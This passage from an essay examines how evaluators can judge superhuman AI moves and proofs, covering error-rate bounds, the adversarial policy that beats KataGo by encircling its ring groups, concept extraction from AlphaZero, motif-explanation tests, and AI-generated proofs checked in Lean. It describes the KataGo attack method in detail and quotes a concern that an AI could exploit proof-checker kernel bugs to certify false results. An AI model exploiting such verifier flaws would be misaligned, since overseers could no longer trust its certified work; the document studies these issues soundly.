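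Written reasons can still help when the judgement is bad. Baig and colleagues asked models to justify each choice between proposals. The justifications suggested that the models were often choosing whichever proposal best answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on that. When the researchers removed the question, the models' accuracy on such pairs rose by 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 pairs. The method is sound because the researchers tested the stated reason by changing what it referred to.

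### A track record instead of a reason

An evaluator may wonder why a source that is nearly always right should need to give reasons. Philosophers have argued about a similar case since 1980, when Laurence BonJour described Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that clairvoyance exists or that he has it. One day Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City, but he has nothing to support the belief. BonJour concluded that Norman is irrational to believe this, however reliable his clairvoyance is.

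BonJour was arguing against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Alvin Goldman, who set out the view in 1979, later replied that the believer must also have no good grounds to distrust the process. Norman has such grounds, because he ought to know that beliefs that come to people with no apparent source are usually worthless. Other philosophers sympathetic to reliabilism distinguish being justified from being able to show it. For example, a child can know that there is a dog in the garden without being able to argue that eyesight is reliable.

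An evaluator is in the position of someone listening to Norman, not of Norman himself. Suppose a friend writes down each of Norman's claims before checking it, and the first 300 all turn out to be true. The friend then has a good reason to believe the next one. That reason comes from Norman's record and has nothing to do with the President or New York, so it would support a claim about Chicago equally well. In the same way, an evaluator can have good grounds for approving a network's move without knowing why the move is good. The evaluator still has to judge how much such a record supports.

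Suppose a source has judged n independent cases without an error, and let p be its true error rate. The chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually ask which error rates would make such a run so unlikely that we can rule them out, and take 5% as the cut-off:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 clean cases, we can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. To get below one in a million takes about three million cases with no errors.

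Masters made 245 moves with queen against rook without once giving up the win. If we treat the moves as independent, their true rate of such errors could still be as high as 1.2%. Leela's network without search erred in about 0.25% of positions in that ending, so the masters' perfect record doesn't show that they are more reliable than the network, which made 4,011 mistakes.

Small error rates also compound over many steps. An agent that errs on 1% of its steps has less than a 1% chance of completing 500 steps without an error. Whether that matters depends on whether later steps can correct earlier errors.

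The bound holds only if future cases come from the same mixture as past ones. Otherwise, a system's record can show improvement while its performance on other cases gets worse. When Miłosz and colleagues trained one copy of their network on chess puzzles alone, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, the largest gain in the study, but its playing strength fell by 258 points.

### KataGo's blind spot

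By 2022, KataGo had played many millions of games against itself and was far stronger than any human Go player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker played KataGo repeatedly and kept whatever worked. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it did not play good Go in any ordinary sense.

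An early version of the attack tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which was easy to fix. The later version exploited a deeper flaw in how KataGo judges whether stones are safe. The attacker lets KataGo form a closed ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. More search doesn't reliably help, and the attack can succeed even when KataGo runs ten million simulations per move. If the network misjudges the ring at the end of each line, searching more lines only repeats the error. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

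This doesn't contradict the 3/n bound. KataGo's record was good evidence that it would rarely lose to opponents like those it had already met. If rings of this kind decided one ordinary game in 100,000, a test of 1,000 games would have about a 1% chance of including such a game. But an attacker makes sure that the rare position comes up every time, so its games don't come from the same mixture as the test games.

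KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust? (2024)* reports that retraining the old attacker produced a new one that won 65% of its games against the repaired network of December 2023. After the developer added positions from that attack too, another round of retraining produced an attacker that won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, even with KataGo running 65,536 simulations per move. The repairs made the attack harder, but the same basic weakness survived both. Each repair also produces a new network, so an evaluator can't assume that a clean record from before the repair still applies.

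KataGo also has weaknesses that appear without anyone trying to provoke them. In *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, Haque, Husna and colleagues tested it on Go endgames that split into separate regions. Mathematicians can work out the exact value of each region and combine these values, much as the Nim sum combines heaps. KataGo played White from 120 positions that White can win by half a point, and lost 11 of them to a program that uses this method. In one of their positions, only one move wins. KataGo's network gave that move a probability of 10%. With 200,000 simulations, KataGo still hadn't chosen it and put its chance of winning at about a third, when the correct figure was 100%.

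In these endgames, the right move has a reason that can be checked within a reasonable budget, at least by an evaluator who knows the theory. The rings are even easier to check. A Go group dies when it has no empty points next to it, so a competent amateur can count the ring's remaining empty points and see that it is in danger. An evaluator who relied on KataGo's record would have approved the moves that lost the ring, while one who counted the empty points could have rejected them.

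## Turning engine moves into reasons people can use

An amateur can see that a ring of KataGo's stones is in danger because Go players worked out long ago why groups die. For many engine moves, nobody has a concept that would make the reason as clear. Researchers have tried to extract such concepts from the engines or find them by comparing good moves with bad ones, and a few have tested whether the results help people play or judge better.

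### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's chess network for ideas that human players lack. They represented a concept as a vector v, which gives a weight to each of the network's internal values, or activations. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

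They found candidates by comparing the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rated lower. Write z⁺ for the activations at a position in the chosen line, and z⁻ for those at the matching point in a weaker line. They looked for a v that satisfies

v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

for all the pairs, while giving weight to as few activations as possible. The score is then higher in positions that AlphaZero steers towards than in those it avoids, and nobody has to name the concept beforehand.

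A network has so many activations that some vector will separate a small set of lines of play by chance, so most candidate concepts may mean nothing. The researchers trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions where a concept was strongly present, and kept the concept only if the weaker version then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter kept only concepts that showed up more clearly in AlphaZero's games than in human ones. It removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

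Four top grandmasters then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. They solved puzzles that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles built on the same concepts. They had to infer each concept from the examples.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the numbers are small. The percentages match twelve puzzles a round for the first three players and sixteen for the fourth. If that is right, the group went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and the fourth player gained only one. No comparison group solved the same puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. "Correct" also meant the move AlphaZero chose, so a player could have improved by getting a feel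 for the kind of move it chooses. The paper discusses one concept that a grandmaster learned and one that failed to transfer.

In the journal version of the study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) called what they had extracted "machine-unique knowledge". The experiment is good evidence that a person can learn at least some of it. But the knowledge passed from a network's intuition to a grandmaster's intuition, so a grandmaster trained this way might approve more of AlphaZero's good moves and still be unable to give another evaluator a reason for them.

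### A reason should fail where the move fails

A stated reason can be true of a position and still be useless. Suppose an evaluator has to decide whether a chess move keeps White's advantage, and the system's reason is that White will have a bishop on the long diagonal. If the bishop would also stand there after a similar move that throws the advantage away, the evaluator has learned nothing about which kind of move this is. In terms of odds,

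odds that the move is good, given the reason = prior odds × P(reason holds | good move) / P(reason holds | bad move).

If the reason holds equally often after good and bad moves, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. If it holds after seven in eight good moves and one in eight bad moves, the fraction is 7, and even odds become 7 to 1.

Which bad moves to count depends on who proposes them. A strong engine seldom makes a crude blunder, so many of its errors will look much like its good moves. A reason that rules out only crude blunders won't exclude those errors.

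Press and Golubev (2026) built a test around such near misses in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*. They took 100 positions from master games in which Stockfish's best move keeps an advantage of about one pawn and another move loses it. Stockfish played several plausible continuations after each of the two moves until it reached quiet positions, which have no check or obvious capture pending. They labeled positions that followed the good move and kept the advantage as positives, and those that followed the weaker move as negatives. To make a near miss, they followed the good line but replaced a late move with a weaker one that loses the advantage, which leaves a board that looks much like a positive.

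A language model receives four positives and four negatives, but no near misses. It must name motifs, which are properties a position either has or lacks, and write each as a short program that returns true or false for any board. Press and Golubev then run the programs on 24 new boards, eight of each kind. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy on any of the three kinds, so a motif that holds on every near miss scores zero regardless of its accuracy on the other two.

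The motif "Black has a pawn on d6", for example, failed in this way. It was true of the positives and false of the negatives only because the two first moves led to different pawn structures. In the near misses, the pawn was still on d6 but the advantage was gone.

When Press and Golubev asked models directly for motifs, most of the answers scored poorly. The best of the eight models reached 17.3%, and Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3.1%. One of Fable 5's motifs was that White's queen stood on d1 and Black's on a5. Another model, Opus 5, gave the motif that each side had a queen and at least one rook. Both motifs fitted all the boards the models had seen but scored zero. One of the exceptions, from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, required an advanced white bishop to attack a square next to Black's king and scored 87.5%.

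A language model can learn to play Go well and still give vague or wrong reasons for its moves. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, trained a model called LoGos to write out its reasoning about a Go position and then choose a move. It predicted strong moves about as well as a program that imitates professionals. Its final stage of training rewarded good moves and accurate estimates of the winning chances, but nothing rewarded correct reasoning. Strong amateur players reviewed 226 of its answers and judged 218 of the moves correct. Of the explanations for those 218 moves, they judged 121 correct, 60 vague and 37 wrong. A typical vague phrase was "establishing strong positional influence", which fits many opening moves. The reviewers also accepted the explanations for four of the eight wrong moves, a rate close to the 56% for correct moves, though eight moves are too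 few for a precise comparison.

### Choosing reasons from a tested library

Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp, has the model build a collection of motifs before it explains anything. The model proposes one motif at a time, and the method runs it on 100,000 positions where the player to move is clearly better and 100,000 where that player is clearly worse. It then computes

Δ = (share of better positions where the motif holds) − (share of worse positions where it holds).

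"Ahead in material", for example, holds in 61.5% of the better positions and 5.5% of the worse ones, so its Δ is 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps a motif if its Δ is above one point and it doesn't largely repeat a stronger motif. After 100 proposals, each model had between 11 and 44 motifs. To explain a move, BinProp chooses up to three motifs from the collection that fit the eight boards shown.

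All eight models improved. Fable 5's average rose from 3.1% to 29.6%, the best result in the study, but the gain for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best model under direct prompting, was small enough to be due to chance. In follow-up tests, picking at random among the motifs that fitted the boards shown worked about as well as BinProp's ranking, and feedback on earlier proposals helped some models but not others. Most of the benefit probably comes from choosing among properties that have already worked on many other positions, so the model doesn't have to invent one for eight boards.

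The scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms. A program that answered true or false by tossing a fair coin would average about 35%, higher than Fable 5's 29.6%, because it would usually get at least a third of each group right. Real motifs behave differently because a lasting feature, such as a pawn on d6, tends to be right or wrong on a whole group of boards at once, which produces many zeros and some high scores. The comparison with direct prompting is still fair because both face the same test. The average shows that a typical reason still fails badly on at least one kind of board, not that Fable 5's reasons are right 30% of the time.

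The average rises to 66.0% if someone who already knows the test results picks the best motif for each position from all those the eight models selected. There are up to 24 motifs to choose from, and the best of 24 coin-tossing programs would average about 60%. A similar caution therefore applies to Press and Golubev's suggestion that better selection could improve the results.

Fifteen titled players, none of them a grandmaster, also compared the explanations without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the preference could be due to chance. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63% of the time. On questions where everyone agreed, they chose BinProp's explanation 74.6% of the time, with an even wider confidence interval. Thirteen of the fifteen players chose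 the explanation with the higher test score more often than not, so the score seems loosely related to something strong players value.

Even a motif with a perfect score would not prove that a move is good. Stockfish supplies the continuations, and its evaluations determine which positions count as good. If its evaluation of a move is wrong, a motif can still explain that evaluation very well. The positions also come 8 to 26 single moves after the decision, so an evaluator who accepts the reason also accepts that play would roughly follow the engine's continuations. Press and Golubev say that they measure how well the ideas separate good positions from bad ones, not whether the engine uses them.

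Some of the motifs are barely single reasons, and 19 of Fable 5's 20 combine several ideas. One holds if the player has a profitable capture, pressure on a weak pawn, an advanced passed pawn, or an attack on the enemy king, provided certain material and safety conditions are also met. A motif with many alternatives fits more positions, but the evaluator then has to work out which alternative applies.

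BinProp also raised every model's score in Go and shogi. In draughts, it raised the scores of seven of the eight models but lowered Fable 5's from 35.5% to 24.1%.

Press and Golubev also applied it to AlphaGo's move 37. They compared the move with KataGo's three highest-ranked alternatives, following each for eight single moves, and found three properties from their collections that hold after move 37 but after none of the alternatives. This makes move 37 one of the few famous engine moves with an explanation that a computer can check. But they don't report scores for these properties on unseen positions or near misses, and a match like this could easily happen by chance. If each property in a collection held in half of all positions, independently of the others, it would have a 1 in 16 chance of holding after move 37 and failing after all three alternatives. Opus 5's Go collection has 35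 properties, so about two of them would fit this pattern even if they had nothing to do with why the move is good.

### What professionals learned from Go programs

The largest body of evidence on whether people learn from superhuman moves comes from professional Go. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, analysed 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals played against each other between January 2014 and March 2020. For each one, they asked Leela Zero, a free program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, what it would have played, and computed

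gap = V(position after the program's move) − V(position after the human's move),

where V is Leela Zero's estimate of the player's chance of winning. The average gap was about 3.5 percentage points per move.

The professionals could study AlphaGo's games from March 2016, including 50 games against itself that DeepMind released in May 2017, but the gap hardly changed. It narrowed markedly only after October 2017, when Leela Zero came out, followed by tools that let players explore its analysis. For any position, these tools showed candidate moves, the estimated chance of winning after each, and the moves the program predicted would follow. A player who disagreed could try another move and see how the program would punish it. Almost all the improvement came in the first 50 moves of the game, with none visible between moves 51 and 140, where the gap was largest.

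South Korea's compulsory military service provided a comparison group, because professionals who were serving when the programs appeared had little time and no powerful computer to study with. Their play did not improve. Compared with them, players who had access gained 0.28 percentage points per move after the open programs came out. Shin and colleagues also checked players who had served in 2015, before the programs appeared, and found that service alone made no significant difference.

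This is good evidence that access to the programs helped. Shin and colleagues also conclude that players learned because they could see the AI's reasoning process and not just its actions, but their data can't rule out other explanations. The new tools showed more about how the program judged a position, but they also gave each player unlimited examples, in positions of the player's choosing, with immediate feedback. A professional could have used them to memorise good opening moves without understanding them. The pattern of improvement fits that account fairly well, because openings, unlike middle games, repeat from game to game.

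The evidence that AlphaGo's games taught little is also weaker than it sounds. For the period before the open programs, the estimated gain over the players in military service was 0.08 points, but the 95% confidence interval, from a loss of about 0.18 to a gain of about 0.34, includes the 0.28 gained later. Because Leela Zero did the grading, a player who copied its habits would have scored better even where another move was just as good.

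An engine can answer every "what if" with a number, but a list of candidate moves with winning chances doesn't give an evaluator the kind of reason they need. A person who can ask enough of those questions may still work out the reason alone, and some of the professionals probably did.

### When a correct rule makes people worse

In *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021) found a case where a correct explanation seems to have done harm. They wanted a game simple enough to solve but unfamiliar to their participants, so they disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game. Two players take turns claiming nine territories, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations correspond to the lines in noughts and crosses.

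A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The rules use pairs, where a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty. To win in two moves, the player makes a move that leaves them with two pairs and the opponent with none, because the opponent can block only one. To win in three, the player makes exactly one pair, which the opponent has to block, and chooses it so that they can win in two after the block.

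The main experiment compared two groups of 29 people recruited online. Both practised on the same positions and saw which moves were right, but one group also saw explanations that the researchers had written from the program's rules. This group did better afterwards than the other group on positions that could be won in two moves (p = 0.028). The explanations made no difference on wins in one move. The two groups had started level on wins in three moves, but the group with explanations got worse after seeing them (p = 0.005).

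Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window", which is similar to Michie's human window but more formal. In their account, the rule in an explanation must be small enough for people to learn whole, since someone who remembers half of it may apply that half confidently and go wrong. The rule must also take less mental work to apply than solving the problem directly. The rule for winning in one move saves no work, because the player can just look for the winning square. The rule for winning in three has seven parts when written out in full, and participants' written answers suggested that they could hold between two and four.

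The evidence for the window is thin. Each test had only five positions of each type, and the researchers estimated how large a rule people could hold from the same participants whose results that estimate was supposed to explain. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, which the researchers attributed to adults already knowing the game and younger pupils being overwhelmed. A small sample of students playing the Island Game showed no clear effect either.

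If the harm is real, it matters for step-by-step grading, because the rule that hurt people was correct and takes one sentence to state. The move it recommends also has a short proof, since the opponent's reply is forced and an evaluator could check a win in three by working through a few lines of play. A person might grade such moves well by tracing those lines and badly by trying to remember the rule. Developers who attach explanations to a system's steps would have to measure whether accurate ones improve the grading.

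### Unfinished translation, or a remainder

People may be able to learn reasons for most superhuman moves, with researchers yet to find them. Or the quality of some moves may depend on so many small considerations that any explanation would be too long to check with the resources available.

Evidence from inside the networks gives the first view some support. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts could be read from AlphaZero's activations, although it had never seen a human game. The paper concludes that researchers should expect to find human-understandable concepts, including new ones, in a wider range of systems than they had thought. The methods are also new. BinProp raised Fable 5's score nearly tenfold without changing the model, which suggests that direct prompting had left the score far below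 the limit.

Other findings suggest that some of what chess engines learn does not match human concepts. As Press and Golubev note, most of the patterns that McGrath and colleagues extracted from AlphaZero's later layers still have no interpretation. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at about grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. This drop is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the last layers have to produce a move and may discard a concept once the network has used it.

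The 97.6% failure rate of AlphaZero's concepts in the teaching test is also not a good measure of how much of its knowledge can't be explained in terms people can use. The student in that test was another network, and many of the rejected vectors were probably accidents of the search for candidates.

The near-miss test could help decide between the two views if researchers also limited the length of a motif. Let s(L) be the best score anyone has achieved on a fixed set of positions with motifs of at most L words. If translation is unfinished, s(L) should keep rising at small L as models and methods improve. If there is a remainder, s(L) should level off at small L and rise only when researchers allow longer motifs. The length at which the score becomes acceptable would then show how large a checking budget the moves need. Chess endings with up to seven pieces would suit this test because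 tablebases could label every board exactly.

An experiment with people would also be useful. One group could study an engine's moves alone, a second the same moves with evaluations, and a third the moves with a stated concept. All three would then have to approve good moves and reject near misses. If unfinished translation is the right explanation, the third group should do increasingly better than the others as the concepts improve, including in the middle game, where the Korean professionals made no visible progress. If the third group never does better than the second, that would be evidence for a remainder but not proof, since the right concept might still be missing.

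## Mathematical proofs: valid steps and unexplained choices

Mathematics is the strongest case for grading steps one at a time, because it has rules that determine whether a line of a proof follows from earlier lines. Chess has no such rule for whether a concept is the right one. But an evaluator can confirm every step of a proof without knowing why the prover chose those steps.

### How a proof assistant checks a step

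A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a file contains the statement of a theorem and its proof. A small core program called the kernel checks each inference against a fixed list of rules. One rule allows a proof to go from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". To check a use of this rule, the kernel compares the new line with only those two earlier lines, so a formal proof is locally checkable from beginning to end.

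People rarely write such small inferences themselves. They usually run programs called tactics, which search for a chain of inferences and pass it to the kernel. A tactic may contain bugs or rely on a neural network's guesses, but the kernel rejects any chain that breaks a rule. The kernel applies the same check whether a proof came from a textbook, a search through billions of cases or an intuition that nobody can explain.

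A valid proof step also can't do the damage that a chess move can. A chess player who makes a move gives up every other move available that turn, whereas someone who adds a line to a proof keeps all the earlier lines and can still prove anything they could prove before. In game terms, every valid inference is value-preserving. An evaluator who approves one without understanding it may waste time but can't make the theorem unprovable.

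Sometimes the certificate is very small compared with the work of finding it. The Jacobian conjecture was that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever a certain determinant, computed from its derivatives, is a nonzero constant. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with help from Anthropic's model Claude Fable. A reader can check such a map with routine algebra, by computing the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified the counterexample in Isabelle, another proof assistant, within a day of the announcement (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

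Lean's guarantee has two limits. The kernel confirms the theorem only as the file states it, so a person still has to read the statement to check that it is the intended one. The kernel may also have bugs. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that past bugs allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such flaws to prove something false. He saw no sign of this happening. By 20 November 2026, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, though several results without one had failed.

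A step that an expert accepts immediately can also require a long formal proof. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026). One proof he likes depends on the fact that a computer can quickly combine some simple operations on strings of bits. He calls this "painfully obviously true" and didn't mention it when he explained the proof to readers in 2025. Proving it in Lean is very complicated because the formal version has to describe in detail what a theoretical computer does.

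### A step that looks arbitrary until the last line

Suppose a system has to prove that n⁴ + 4 is never prime when n is a whole number greater than 1. It writes:

1. n⁴ + 4 = (n⁴ + 4n² + 4) − 4n²
2. = (n² + 2)² − (2n)²
3. = (n² − 2n + 2)(n² + 2n + 2)

The smaller factor equals (n − 1)² + 1, which is at least 2, so the number isn't prime. For n = 10, the proof gives 10,004 = 82 × 122.

Line 1 adds 4n² and takes it away again. It is plainly valid, but so is adding and removing any other quantity. Another system might begin with

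n⁴ + 4 = (n⁴ − 4n² + 4) + 4n² = (n² − 2)² + (2n)².

This is just as valid and tidy, but it leaves a sum of two squares, which has no general factorisation, whereas a difference of two squares always factors. An evaluator who knows to aim for a difference of squares can see the purpose of line 1 at once. Anyone else has to read as far as line 3, after which the reason takes one sentence to state.

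A proof assistant doesn't need line 1. If the system writes down the two factors, a tactic can multiply them out and the kernel can confirm the result. The shortest certificate therefore leaves out the only step that required an idea. An evaluator who graded only validity would also give full marks to a system that added and subtracted terms forever.

Experts can also check every step of a proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that in 1985 his doctoral adviser, Michael Sipser, asked him to read an early manuscript of an important lemma by Johan Håstad. Fortnow spent many hours on it until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the details, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He understood the lemma only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different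 proof of it.

### The proofs of October 2026

In October 2026, AI systems produced proofs of several famous conjectures. Most of the proofs have Lean certificates, but few are easy to read. They are a test of whether strange but valid steps have short reasons.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n on-off switches to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve up to three switches. Trying every setting takes 2^n attempts. The hypothesis said that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than zero. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm replaces cn with a quantity proportional to

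n × log log n / √(log n),

which falls below any fixed fraction of n once n is large enough.

Anthropic refuted the hypothesis independently. Its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, after producing 14 million tokens, or roughly ten million words. The paper's public record includes the label "Human understanding: some parts".

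OpenAI's paper is 67 pages long, according to Hermes's *ETH Is Dead* (2026). Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) relays a report in *Science* that the paper's first version was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent ten days rewriting it.

OpenAI released its paper on 26 October, and by 28 October Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. Fortnow recommended starting with O'Donnell's. On 21 November Siggy, a blogger with a doctorate in physics, published a rough outline in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026). A week later *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass that relies on no earlier paper. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively to explore definitions and possible constructions, but say the main ideas behind their constructions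 are their own.

O'Donnell and Kintali managed this partly by refuting the hypothesis without trying to match OpenAI's running time. Similarly, the rules for chess endings became teachable once slower wins were allowed. The Lean version of OpenAI's proof also establishes a slightly slower running time than the paper does. Szeider read the formal statement and confirmed that it expresses the intended result for that weaker bound. Anthropic kept its own statement file short so that a reader could make the same kind of check.

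The Unique Games Conjecture took longer to explain. It concerns equations of the form x − y = b, in arithmetic that wraps around at a prime p, as a clock wraps around at 12. Subhash Khot conjectured that even if some assignment satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. On 6 October, OpenAI published a proof with a Lean certificate.

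Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, started reading the paper that night. Her husband quotes her text messages in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She found the paper "impossible to read" without help from an AI model. She had to ask OpenAI's model Astra what one component did, and it pieced together a clear statement from claims scattered through the paper. The proof relies on a code, a way of writing an answer as a long string so that a test can detect errors by reading only a few symbols. Earlier attempts had used two standard codes, the long code and the Hadamard code. She called this one "completely new", "bizarre" and "some alien craziness".

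By the end of the month Moshkovitz had studied the proof with Khot, Håstad, Dor Minzer and other colleagues, and given two whiteboard talks on it. *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026) reprints the abstract of her next talk, which describes the main innovation as "Hadamard with a noise test". On 4 November she lectured for three hours on why the older codes had failed and how the new one avoids their limitations.

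The strangest choice in the proof had a reason, and specialists could name it in under four weeks. But the name means little to anyone who doesn't know the Hadamard code, and the lecture ended before she reached the soundness analysis, which shows that wrong answers can't pass the test too often. In October she also thought there might be a proof that uses a more natural code. If she is right, the strange construction is one way to prove the theorem, and people may eventually prefer another.

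For the local smoothing conjecture, the certificate again came well before any explanation. Christopher Sogge conjectured in 1991, roughly, that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so at a typical moment they focus much less sharply than at the worst one. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (杨, 2026), OpenAI had a proof for every dimension on 18 October and a Lean version the next day. The key step was constructing a new auxiliary partial differential equation, a far more elaborate version of adding and subtracting 4n².

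The outside experts OpenAI consulted advised it to publish the model's own text immediately, and it did so on 26 October. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says that the company asked experts to organise groups to understand them.

Part of the delay in explaining these proofs comes from how companies release them. In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, produced with a Claude model. By then, human experts had gone through the proof, and four researchers at MIT and Stanford had written an exposition. Aaronson had known about the proof for several weeks, and the experts probably needed some of that time, but readers never had to start from the machine's version alone.

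These results aren't a fair sample of hard mathematics. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that the 372 problems solved in OpenAI's release of 6 October were under 10% of those given to the system. The unsolved ones may have longer proofs or need stranger ideas.

### Proofs that have stayed huge

The four-colour theorem says that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by supposing that some maps need five colours and considering the smallest one. They showed that it would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, a computer confirmed that the map could be made smaller and still need five colours, which contradicts its being the smallest. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas reduced the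 number of arrangements to 633, still far too many to check comfortably by hand.

A much larger proof settled the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which asks whether it is possible to colour the whole numbers from 1 to n red or blue so that no three of them with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The first half has a short proof, a list of 7,824 colours that a laptop can check in an instant. For the second half, their program split the possible colourings into about a million cases and ruled each one out, producing a proof of 200 terabytes.

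Each line of that proof follows from earlier ones by a simple rule, so a computer can check the whole proof. No one has found a reason why the limit is 7,825. There may be no reason beyond the fact that the triples below 7,825 still allow a valid coloring and the triples up to it don't.

A proof from November 2026 has joined these, at least for now. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that it passed several independent checks, but that an attempt at a readable version, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop", ran past 250,000 pages. Reading that many pages at two minutes each would take almost a year without breaks.

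Formal detail accounts for some of the 17.4 million lines, as Fortnow's example suggests, but probably not for most of them, given the size of the readable version. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shrank to 18 pages in about a month, but its first published version was only 67 pages, so it offers little guidance here.

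### Does a proof have to be surveyable?

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the four-colour theorem had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can check it from beginning to end. Nobody had checked the computer's part of Appel and Haken's proof in this way. Mathematicians accepted that part because they trusted the computer, and that trust rests on experience, as trust in a telescope does.

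Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians in which a genius named Simon proves many theorems in the usual way. Later Simon announces results whose proofs are too long to write down, and his colleagues come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that "by computer" had the same logical form, although people had better grounds for trusting computers.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people recognise one. Mathematicians want a proof to be surveyable because otherwise they can't tell whether it is correct. If a computer gives them another reliable way to tell, it changes how they check proofs without changing the concept of proof.

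Teller's reply is convincing on whether the theorem is true, and later work has strengthened it. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal version of the four-colour proof in the proof assistant Coq, so mathematicians no longer had to trust programs written specially for the theorem. Simon's colleagues can't inspect his reasoning, but a person can read the rules of Coq's or Lean's kernel, and someone else can write a second kernel and rerun the proof.

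But mathematicians also survey proofs to learn from them. In an update to his October post, Aaronson wrote that if mathematicians understood the ideas in OpenAI's papers, they could use them to do all sorts of new things. Mathematicians can't learn from a certificate for the four-colour theorem which ideas might work elsewhere. An evaluator doesn't need this knowledge to grade a single proof, but it is necessary for deciding what a system should try next.

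### Short theorems with enormous proofs

Even a perfect mathematician couldn't always find a short proof, because in some systems none exists. In 1936 Kurt Gödel announced that moving to a stronger logical system can shorten some proofs by almost any factor. Choose any function f that a computer can calculate, such as f(k) = 2^k. Then there are theorems, provable in both systems, for which

length of the shortest proof in the weaker system > f(length of the shortest proof in the stronger one).

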